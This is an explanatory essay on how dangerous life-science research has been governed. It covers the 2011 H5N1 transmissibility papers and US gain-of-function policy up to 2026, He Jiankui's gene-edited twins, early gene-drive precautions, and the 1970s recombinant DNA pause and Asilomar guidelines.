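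In 2007 the board recommended that the government write guidelines and a code of conduct, so that researchers and their institutions would report possible risks at the earliest stage of a project. The plan relied heavily on scientists to monitor their own and their colleagues' work. The board also recommended preparing ways to communicate sensitive results, including restricted publication. The government adopted little of this plan because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures. "We tended to back off", said David Fidler, a professor of international law at Indiana University.

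The board could advise but not stop an experiment, and nobody had to send it research proposals. Reviewing papers was not one of its formal duties, though NIH occasionally asked it to do so. The first two papers it reviewed, in 2005, were about reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, and the board recommended publishing both in full. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who was the board's acting chair in 2012, later regretted that members had not had more time to consider them.

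### What the funders' reviewers checked

In 2006 NIH convened an expert panel to set priorities for bird flu research. Among other projects, the panel called for experiments on how the virus might evolve to spread from person to person, a dangerous line of research. NIH then commissioned and funded several of these experiments, including one by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at both the University of Tokyo and the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

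Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, said its members paid close attention to the work's strict safety requirements, but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". Safety reviewers ask whether a virus could escape from the laboratory or infect the people working there. A dual-use reviewer would also have asked whether someone elsewhere could use the results to make a weapon. A laboratory with excellent locks, filters and training can still publish instructions that make an attack easier.

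Keim said that the experiments fell into at least two of Fink's classes, because they deliberately changed the virus's host range and made it more transmissible. This judgment doesn't depend much on hindsight, because the list was public two years before the panel met and its classes matched the purpose of the experiments, not a surprising result. Reviewers only had to compare each proposal with the seven classes, without predicting when anyone would succeed.

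Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. On 12 October, eight members of the advisory board received his manuscript and Kawaoka's by courier, with instructions to protect the contents and destroy them after review. Both teams had finished their experiments by then, so the board could advise only on what to publish. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist on the board, said that no member wanted to discuss such matters "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

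### Withhold, then publish

The rest of the board soon joined the review, and its members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended such a restriction. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, had been uncomfortable with withholding information but came to think that others could repeat the work too easily. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, supported the research but argued for caution because nobody can take back a published paper.

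The advice became public in December, and the US health department said it would follow it. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers called for a temporary halt to experiments that might produce highly dangerous, highly transmissible H5N1 strains, according to a summary by the National Academies. The halt was the only step that winter that stopped any experiments. It was voluntary, so the researchers could also decide when to start again. They did so in January 2013, as Yandell reported the following month in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

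In February the World Health Organization (WHO) held a closed meeting in Geneva. The attendees, mostly academic flu researchers, recommended publishing both papers in full once the authors had dealt with security and communication issues. NIH then asked its advisory board to reconsider. At a meeting on 29 and 30 March, the board read revised manuscripts and questioned Fouchier, reportedly for two hours. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

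New information explains part of the reversal. The researchers had clarified how dangerous the viruses were and explained the benefits more fully, and the board had come to see Kawaoka's virus as the lesser threat. But members had also learned that partial publication was practically impossible. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told them that export controls and freedom-of-information laws in other countries would prevent anyone from quickly setting up a system for selective sharing. Withholding data might also damage a new international agreement on sharing flu samples, because countries such as Indonesia, which had suffered badly from H5N1, could take it as a refusal to share what they needed. The board could therefore vote only for full publication or none.

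Keim and several other members said they would still have preferred controlled access. The March vote is therefore poor evidence that the November advice was wrong. If the government had acted in 2007 on the recommendation to prepare for restricted publication, the board might have had a third option. Szilard's plan to withhold fission papers had also needed several countries to agree before there was anything to hide.

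Other members objected to how NIH ran the meeting. Osterholm complained that the presentations were one-sided and designed to favour publication. The board's director disputed this. Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had too little time to assess new data. NIH had funded the flu experiments, ran the board and paid for the research of some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

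### The dispute over benefits and accidents

Virologists who defend these experiments argue that flu viruses will keep changing whether or not anyone studies them. If scientists know which genetic changes help a virus spread between mammals, health agencies can look for those changes in samples from birds and people. They can then decide which vaccine strains to prepare and stockpile. Some researchers also hope to find drugs that work against whole families of viruses.

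Critics doubt that the benefits are large, or that achieving them requires making a more dangerous virus. Safer methods include computer modelling, work on vaccines that protect against many strains, and faster vaccine manufacturing. A list of mutations helps only if somebody collects samples often enough, sequences them quickly and acts on the results. A wild virus might also become transmissible through mutations that aren't on the list.

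GAO found that this kind of research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts did not broadly agree on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The evidence was thin, consisting of eleven relevant publications from a literature search, seven of them commentaries, along with biosecurity reports and interviews with eight experts. The finding is therefore more useful as a summary of expert opinion than as a measure of the benefits.

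The two sides disagree much more about accidents. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby used American records suggesting about two laboratory-acquired infections per thousand years of work in a high-containment laboratory. They multiplied this rate by a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. This gave each laboratory a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic each year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of causing one.

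Fouchier replied that general accident records did not apply to his laboratory because it had extra protections for its staff. He calculated that such work would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, mainly because the two sides disagreed about which accidents were relevant and how well precautions work. Better records would help, but the Congressional Research Service notes that institutions have different reporting requirements and that no single database collects the incidents.

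NIH commissioned a study of gain-of-function experiments from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which delivered its final report in 2016. The firm found that only a small share of the experiments added much to the risk that natural strains already pose. It also found that some benefits were immediate, such as strains that grow well enough for vaccine production, while the use of transmissibility studies in surveillance depended more on further advances in science and monitoring. Using the study, the advisory board proposed extra federal oversight for the small subset of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

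Gryphon could not determine in its study whether the benefits outweighed the risks. The data on human error in laboratories were too poor to estimate how often accidents would happen, so Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. It assessed the benefits qualitatively, so nobody can subtract the risks from them. Some researchers conclude that such a study can't reliably settle the question. Others reply that people in other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data.

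The uncertainty makes it hard to justify either banning the research completely or leaving it unrestricted. The case for independent review before an experiment starts is much stronger, because a review could prevent a pandemic if Fouchier's critics are right, and would add only some months and paperwork if he is right.

### Rules from 2012 to 2026

The government released its first policy for dual-use research on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting. It required federal agencies to identify and monitor projects they funded that involved certain dangerous agents and fell into classes much like Fink's. Inglesby welcomed the policy because reviewers could now raise concerns at the start of a project. Keim objected that it let people with a stake in the research make the decision.

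The government issued this policy about four months after the board's first recommendation in November 2011. The Fink report had come out more than seven years before Fouchier's talk in Malta, so almost all the lead time had passed before the government decided to act. The necessary preparation took longer than four months, however, since universities did not get their own detailed oversight duties until a second policy in 2014.

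| Step | What it followed | Who could stop an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to withhold details, December 2011 | Two finished studies | Nobody, since the advice covered only publication |
| Researchers' pause, January 2012 | Public dispute over the studies | The researchers themselves |
| Vote to publish, March 2012 | The same dispute | Nobody, for the same reason as in December |
| First dual-use policy, March 2012 | The same dispute | Agencies, by refusing or ending funding |
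| Funding pause, October 2014 | The bird flu dispute and accidents in government laboratories | The government, by withholding money |
| Review framework, 2017 | The 2014 pause | The health department, by refusing funding |
| Broader policy, May 2024 | COVID-19 and the Wuhan experiments | Agencies, by refusing or ending funding |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Continued dispute over the same experiments | Agencies, by suspending funding |
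| Funding ban, July 2026 | The 2025 order | Agencies, by cutting off funding; researchers must also halt banned work themselves |

The 2014 pause applied to experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts it thought the pause covered. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance on how agencies should review such work. That December the health department issued a framework for deciding what to fund, and no other agency produced one.

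The 2017 framework was in place before COVID-19, but in January 2023 GAO reported that it did not make clear how the department reviewed and approved proposals, and that gaps might let some research go ahead without proper oversight. GAO recommended clearer standard terms and more public information about the reviews. The department had done neither by December 2025.

Where COVID-19 came from is still disputed. In December 2024 the majority on a House of Representatives subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident was the likely cause, while the minority considered both an accident and a natural origin plausible. Suspicion of an accident changed policy anyway. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the May 2024 policy widened the range of experiments needing special review, though less than an earlier proposal would have. Zimmer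 and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, the month the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Lipsitch cautiously supported tighter rules, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought the order was worded so broadly that it could stop fairly safe and useful studies. NIH suspended funding for affected projects in June. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. About 40 projects were still on hold in September 2026, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

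On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bars federal money for an experiment that meets two conditions:

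- It aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include greater transmissibility, a changed host range, resistance to vaccines or drugs, and the recreation of an extinct pathogen.
- It could seriously harm society, for example by causing an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

The bird flu experiments of 2011 would probably meet both. A footnote leaves some room for argument by directing reviewers to weigh what the research might contribute to medical countermeasures.

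If it is unclear whether an experiment meets the definition, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. This answers Keim's 2012 complaint, though the body only recommends and the agency still decides. Like the board's 2007 plan, the system depends on researchers to recognise and declare risky work, but it adds penalties. A researcher whose project turns out to meet the definition must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If such work goes unrecognised or unreported, researchers and institutions can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project carries no such risk.

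Microbiologists have criticised the breadth of the ban. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would hamper the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even Lipsitch thought the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it, as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

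Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to tell institutions how to apply the rules. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist and showed no NIH guidance for it. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already on hold stay on hold until that guidance and the review body are in place. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

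The ban covers only federally funded work. It does not prohibit research done entirely on a computer, such as designing a pathogen, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report risky experiments paid for by others, but a company that takes no such money is only encouraged to follow similar rules. Gryphon estimated in 2023 that the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. According to the policy, the government would need new legislation to stop dangerous experiments in the private sector.

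## CRISPR: the first gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that a woman had given birth to twin girls from embryos he had edited. No government agency had reviewed his plans, whereas NIH had to approve the money for the bird flu experiments of 2011. Prominent scientists had been warning against such births since early 2015. Dozens of people knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing, and none of them made it public.

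CRISPR is a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. Researchers adapted it in 2012 from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. A short piece of custom-made RNA guides a cutting enzyme to the matching stretch of DNA. The cell then repairs the cut, often losing or adding a few DNA letters, which can disable a gene. If scientists supply a template, the cell may instead copy it to make the repair.

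To treat a patient, doctors edit somatic cells, such as blood cells, whose DNA does not pass to children. They can take blood cells out, edit them and check the result before putting them back. An edit to a one-cell embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including eggs or sperm, so later generations may inherit any mistake. Embryo edits are also much harder to check. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, a problem called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may not match the rest.

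### The warnings of 2015

In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory had published the first paper on CRISPR as a gene editor, met with a small group of scientists and ethicists in Napa, California, to discuss editing embryos. They modelled the meeting on the 1975 Asilomar meeting, and two of Asilomar's organisers, David Baltimore and Paul Berg, took part.

In *Nature* that March, Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene therapy company, and four colleagues asked scientists to stop editing human embryos, even for research. A week later in *Science*, the Napa group supported research but strongly discouraged anyone from trying to produce a gene-edited child, even where the law might allow it.

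In April a team under Junjiu Huang in Guangzhou published the first CRISPR experiment on human embryos, using 86 that could not have developed into babies. Of the 54 embryos the team tested, CRISPR had cut the target gene in 28, and only four clearly carried the intended change. The team also found mosaicism, meaning that cells within the same embryo differed genetically, and cuts in the wrong places in the genome.

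The American, British and Chinese academies then held the International Summit on Human Gene Editing in Washington in December. Its organising committee declared that "it would be irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight. The committee found that no proposal met these conditions, but it did not say who would decide when one did.

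Few dangerous capabilities have been predicted so completely. By the end of 2015, published papers showed that scientists could edit human embryos and how they did it. The materials were cheap, and fertility clinics already knew how to handle embryos. The date was uncertain mainly because anyone with a willing clinic could try at any time. The lead time, from the Napa meeting to the twins' birth in October 2018, was three years and nine months.

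### "Might be permitted"

In February 2017 the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* took a more permissive position. In the committee's view, trials of heritable editing "might be permitted", but only after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. The National Academies' press release, *With stringent oversight heritable human genome editing could be allowed*, gave the committee's view that "caution does not mean prohibition". The committee set out ten conditions and admitted that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" were "necessarily vague", because societies and doctors would interpret them differently.

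In *Human Germline Genome Editing*, Françoise Baylis (2017), a bioethicist who had helped write the 2015 statement, asked how the American academies had moved germline editing from "irresponsible" to "permissible" in fourteen months. Her criticism was fair, at least on public consent. The 2015 statement required a broad consensus before anyone went ahead, whereas the academies' 2017 conditions called for continuing public participation. The academies were still strict about safety and said the technique was not ready to try in people.

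He Jiankui applied for ethics approval on 7 March 2017, about three weeks after the report came out. According to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*, he told the hospital's reviewers in the application that the US academies had "for the first time" approved editing embryos to treat serious disease. The academies are advisory and cannot approve experiments.

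At a dinner in Hong Kong in November 2018, the bioethicist Alta Charo, another of the report's authors, asked He Jiankui whether he understood its principles. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria", he replied, as reported by Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*. Comparing his experiment with seven of the ten conditions shows how far he was from complying:

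| Condition in the 2017 report | The experiment |
|---|---|
| No reasonable alternative | The clinic washed the fathers' sperm, which already kept HIV from the children |
| Only to prevent a serious disease | HIV is serious, but the children would have faced only the ordinary risk of catching it later |
| Only genes that cause the disease or strongly predispose to it | The normal CCR5 gene causes no disease, though HIV uses its protein to enter cells |
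| Only changes to a version common in healthy people | Neither twin has the natural protective version |
| Credible data from earlier studies | Tests in mice, monkeys and discarded embryos, with safety problems He Jiankui had himself described as unresolved |
| Rigorous oversight during the trial | One hospital approval, which the hospital later disowned |
| As much openness as patients' privacy allows | Public registration in November 2018, after the birth |

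The vague term "serious disease" helped He Jiankui, since nobody denies that HIV is one. But any independent reviewer would have noticed most of his other failures to meet the academies' conditions. They had written those conditions for a regulator to apply, and in Shenzhen he applied them to his own work.

### The experiment and its approval

He Jiankui recruited couples through an AIDS advocacy group. In each couple, the man had HIV and the woman did not. He said he wanted to make their children resistant to HIV for life, to spare them the stigma their parents had suffered. The first two couples discussed the consent forms with him in June 2017, and eight couples enrolled in all. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) note in *Making sense of it all* that the form called the project AIDS vaccine research and did not explain what edits in the wrong place might do. He Jiankui also did not tell the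 couples that he had a financial interest in genetic testing companies.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 clearly ruled out placing a genetically modified embryo in a womb, but they had no legal force. They were a norm, which relies on conscience and the disapproval of colleagues. A rule with an enforcer also gives some body the duty to check and the power to stop or punish. Britain had such a rule. Laboratories there need a licence from a national authority to work on human embryos, and implanting an edited one is a crime. The United States had acquired one in the same month as the 2015 summit, when Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear clinical trials, from considering any that involved edited embryos.

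In Shenzhen, only a hospital ethics committee had to review the plan. Seven people apparently signed the approval at the HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital. The committee's chair had been a director of Direct Genomics, He Jiankui's DNA sequencing company. After the news broke, the hospital said the committee had never met about the plan and that it suspected forgery.

Provincial investigators also found that the team had forged ethics papers. They said healthy people had taken blood tests in place of the husbands, because the rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. Cohen points out that the investigators published no proof of this and that He Jiankui had not publicly admitted any wrongdoing. The safeguard was weak whether or not the signatures on the ethics papers were real. If they were, a former director of He Jiankui's company had chaired the review, and if they were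 forged, nobody checked them against the hospital's records for twenty months.

The editing only partly succeeded. He Jiankui chose the CCR5 gene because some people are born with 32 letters missing from both copies, which makes them highly resistant to most strains of HIV. Neither twin has that deletion. According to his slides, one girl gained a letter in one copy and lost four in the other. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so these changes garble the rest of the instructions and have probably disabled both copies. Her sister lost 15 letters from one copy, which removes five whole groups but leaves the rest readable, and her other copy is normal. He Jiankui acknowledged that she would not be protected.

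Nobody has shown that either girl's cells resist HIV, and Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) still reports no proof of protection. Even someone with no working CCR5 can catch HIV strains that enter cells through a different protein. He Jiankui told the Hong Kong summit that the edits were on target, but Chen and colleagues report unintended changes elsewhere in the girls' genomes. Outside scientists have not been able to examine the children's DNA to settle this. The experiment showed only that an edited embryo can develop into a living child. A court later confirmed that a third baby had been born.

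### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known about it or suspected it. Cohen interviewed several of them, and their reactions ranged from anger to congratulation.

Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who had helped write the 2017 report, heard of He Jiankui's plan in early 2018. Porteus spent at least half an hour explaining to him why it was wrong, and assumed he had persuaded him. But He Jiankui had already transferred one edited embryo, which had not led to a pregnancy. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, spent many hours trying to influence He Jiankui. About a month before the news broke, Hurlbut came to suspect that He Jiankui had tried to implant an edited embryo, according to the Sentinel Colorado.

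In April 2018, He Jiankui told several people connected with Direct Genomics that a woman was pregnant. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised the company, replied that he would "rather not be kept in the loop on this" and warned that the experiment risked the child's health. Stephen Quake, a Stanford scientist who had once supervised He Jiankui, had advised him against the experiment and then told him to get proper approval. When Quake heard of the pregnancy, he wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"

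The geneticist Yu Jun and Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's doctoral adviser, sat in on the first consent meeting. Yu said he had not known of any plan to implant edited embryos and that what was happening in the room "was not my business". Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, relays a 2022 report that Deem regularly received data during the trial. Deem's lawyers deny this.

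Those who had doubts about the experiment had no obvious body to report it to. Most lived outside China and may not have known its rules, and no international office took such reports. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, writes that those who spoke publicly defended their silence by saying they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended. This is a fair defence for Porteus, who heard about an approved plan and argued against it, but not for anyone who knew of the pregnancy in April. The twins had already been edited by then, but speaking up might have prevented the third birth.

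Chen and colleagues argue that professional codes oblige scientists to report serious misconduct even if doing so somewhat damages their reputation. They consider the confidants who stayed silent partly complicit, because the experiment ended as soon as the public learned of it. They accept that private scientific correspondence deserves some protection, but not when it reveals a clinical experiment like this one.

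A quiet report to local officials might have achieved less. In a text message that Cohen obtained, He Jiankui said he had discussed the timing of his announcement with a "Mayor Xie". Two people close to He Jiankui said this was a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district, who did not respond to Cohen. China's powerful surveillance system doesn't show that the government was watching He Jiankui, so George Church, a Harvard geneticist, went much too far when he concluded from it that the government knew everything.

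### Three explanations

Medical Xpress quoted Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying of the team, "They went rogue". Much of the evidence fits that description. In January 2017, He Jiankui told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before resolving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible", but five weeks later he applied to do it. In July, he urged an American audience to go slowly but did not mention that his trial was under way. However, he also confided in dozens of people, and Church said he "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'".

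Baltimore, who co-chaired the Hong Kong summit, called the affair a failure of self-regulation by scientists. Richard Hynes, who helped write the 2017 report, agreed that self-regulation had failed here but still wanted it alongside government rules. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither explains what self-regulation could have done in this case. Porteus and Mello voiced their disapproval, which is the main thing colleagues are expected to do to uphold a norm, and He Jiankui ignored them.

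A third group of critics blames leading scientists for treating germline editing as inevitable. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, argues that small committees led by scientists contributed to what happened by failing to draw a clear enough line. In *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*, Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019) point out that He Jiankui cited the words and actions of American and British scientists. Chen and colleagues add that China richly rewarded scientific firsts. The *People's Daily* website hailed the twins as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article when the condemnation began.

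The dates weaken the charge against the 2017 report. According to the provincial investigators, He Jiankui started organising his team in June 2016, eight months before the report appeared. The report gave him an argument to put before reviewers, but he already had the idea. Charo doubts that he would have stopped if the committee had called for a moratorium.

The field's permissive attitude best explains why He Jiankui expected praise, and his deceit explains how he got past the hospital. But he could go ahead because no official had to check and approve the project before a doctor implanted an edited embryo. A licensing authority might have caught the forgeries by phoning the hospital, whatever his motives or the field's attitude.

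### Law in China and proposals elsewhere

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court convicted them of practising medicine without a licence, because China had no specific law against what they had done. An amendment to the criminal code that took effect in March 2021 made implanting an edited human embryo an offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

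That law came 27 months after the scandal. If China had begun work on it in April 2015, when Huang's team published, and had moved at the same speed, the law would have been in force by July 2017, probably before the first edited embryo was implanted. This estimate may be too optimistic, because scandals speed up legislation, but it suggests that China had enough time to pass the law and delayed.

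International bodies have moved more slowly. The organisers of the 2018 summit condemned the experiment but also wrote that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials, as quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. In March 2019 prominent scientists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on using it to make babies. The WHO published a governance framework in 2021 and recommended a way for people to report illegal or unsafe research. This would have given He Jiankui's confidants somewhere to report him, but the WHO can't compel any country to act on a report. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

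No country's law explicitly permits heritable editing, according to Wits University. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on it from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision. The same month, bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called in a medical journal for enforceable international rules, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

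### Companies that want to edit embryos

NPR (2025) reported in August that a start-up called Manhattan Project was the first company to announce plans for gene-edited babies. Its co-founder Cathy Tie, a Canadian entrepreneur, is He Jiankui's former wife. The company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 over what Tie described online as "co-founder conflict". Her next company, Origin Genomics, called the closure a "constructive conclusion" in its press release. According to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026), Origin aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

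The chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has invested in another company, Preventive, which has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, estimated that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three gene and cell therapy organisations thought it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks.

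Few families need germline modification to avoid disease. IVF clinics can already test embryos and choose a healthy one, unless every embryo a couple produces would inherit the disorder. An analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, though sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of couples certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Berry's commercial conclusion, written on a slide, was that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". But intelligence and similar traits depend on many genes as well as upbringing, so researchers do not know which changes would produce the child buyers want.

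The technology has improved since 2018. In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University had altered two sites in human embryos with base editing, which changes DNA letters without cutting through both strands. The team did not use the embryos to start a pregnancy. Alexis Komor, who helped develop such tools, suggested that the work may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists. Better tools don't solve the testing problem, because a clinic still cannot examine every cell without destroying the embryo.

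The American ban is about a hundred words long, and Congress has to renew it every year as part of a spending bill. Manhattan Genomics said it was lobbying to change the ban. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use treatments the FDA has not approved, as a way around federal restrictions. Origin says it will follow federal and state regulations. The headline of Kleeman's (2026) interview, *‘There is no way to stop this’*, shows that talk of inevitability has continued since the scandal. Yet the ban has so far kept embryo editing out of American clinics, which casts some doubt on that claim.

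### Gene drives, where the warning came from the inventors

CRISPR also made gene drives practical. An animal with one copy of an ordinary edited gene passes it to half its offspring. A gene drive carries the instructions for CRISPR, so it cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive. Nearly all the offspring then inherit it. If carriers always mated with non-carriers, about one in a thousand descendants would have an ordinary edit after ten generations, compared with about three in four for a drive that 97 percent of each carrier's offspring inherit. Such a drive could spread through wild mosquitoes and stop them carrying malaria, or damage an ecosystem if someone released it by mistake.

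In July 2014 the biologist Kevin Esvelt, working with George Church and others at Harvard, described how to build a CRISPR gene drive before they had made one. They published the risks along with the method, proposed precautions, and called for public discussion. Only eight months later, in March 2015, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier in California reported a working drive in fruit flies that was passed to about 97 percent of offspring. They had kept the flies behind several physical barriers. When Esvelt's colleagues built drives in yeast, they split the components so that the drive could not spread on its own outside the laboratory. That August, members of both groups joined other researchers in recommending that every gene drive experiment use more than one form of confinement.

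The group's task was much easier than preventing gene-edited babies. Researchers could adopt the first precautions in their own laboratories within weeks, without waiting for a law, and had little to gain by skipping them. But the group had no power over a laboratory that ignored its advice. Esvelt later said he had been wrong to suggest using ordinary self-spreading gene drives for conservation, because even a small release could spread them across borders.

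## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: two cases of early action

The biologists who recommended extra confinement for gene drives in 2015 had a precedent from the 1970s, when scientists learned to join DNA from different species, creating what they called recombinant DNA. Some of those scientists asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments until there were rules for them, which NIH issued two years later. In December 2024 another group of biologists asked for restraint much earlier, before anyone could make the organism they feared.

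### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to attach DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the result into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. In June, Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher who taught there, phoned Berg to object. He feared that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people and spread tumour genes.

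Berg asked other scientists, and none could assure him that the risk was zero. His team joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube and published the result in 1972, but did not put the joined DNA into bacteria. Berg listened to Pollack even though Pollack had no more authority over him than Matthew Porteus had over He Jiankui.

Soon the decision no longer rested with one laboratory. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, found a much simpler way to put foreign genes into bacteria. After Boyer described it at a conference that June, the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In their letter, which *Science* published in September, they asked the academy to study the hazards and consider guidelines.

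The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would give bacteria DNA from animal viruses. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. No one is known to have violated the pause.

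About 140 scientists, along with a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The scientists agreed to replace the general pause with graded precautions, while continuing to avoid a few of the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines based on their agreement.

The NIH guidelines came nearly two years after the open letter. Cohen and Boyer's method already worked in 1974, so without the pause a competent laboratory could probably have put tumour virus DNA into bacteria within months, well before there were rules. The pause gave NIH more time by delaying the experiments. Organisations facing a quantum computer can't delay the machine, so Mosca advises them to start sooner.

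### Containment matched to risk

The participants at Asilomar ranked experiments by how plausibly they could cause harm, and assigned stricter precautions to each higher rank. They could not calculate how dangerous an experiment was, because nobody had done the experiments.

NIH's guidelines used two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, which meant ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, an idea that the biologist Sydney Brenner had championed at Asilomar. At the second of three biological levels, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going under conditions like those in nature. If a technician accidentally washed a million of them down a sink, the expected number of survivors would be

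10⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01,

so only about one such accident in a hundred would leave a survivor. This protection did not depend on the technician being careful, whereas locks and filters did.

Researchers could use weaker physical containment if they used stronger biological containment. DNA from monkeys or people might contain undetected viruses able to infect humans, so experiments that put it into bacteria needed either P4 with the second biological level or P3 with the third. Experiments with DNA from bacteria that already exchanged genes with *E. coli* needed only P1. The guidelines banned a few experiments, such as copying the genes for very potent toxins.

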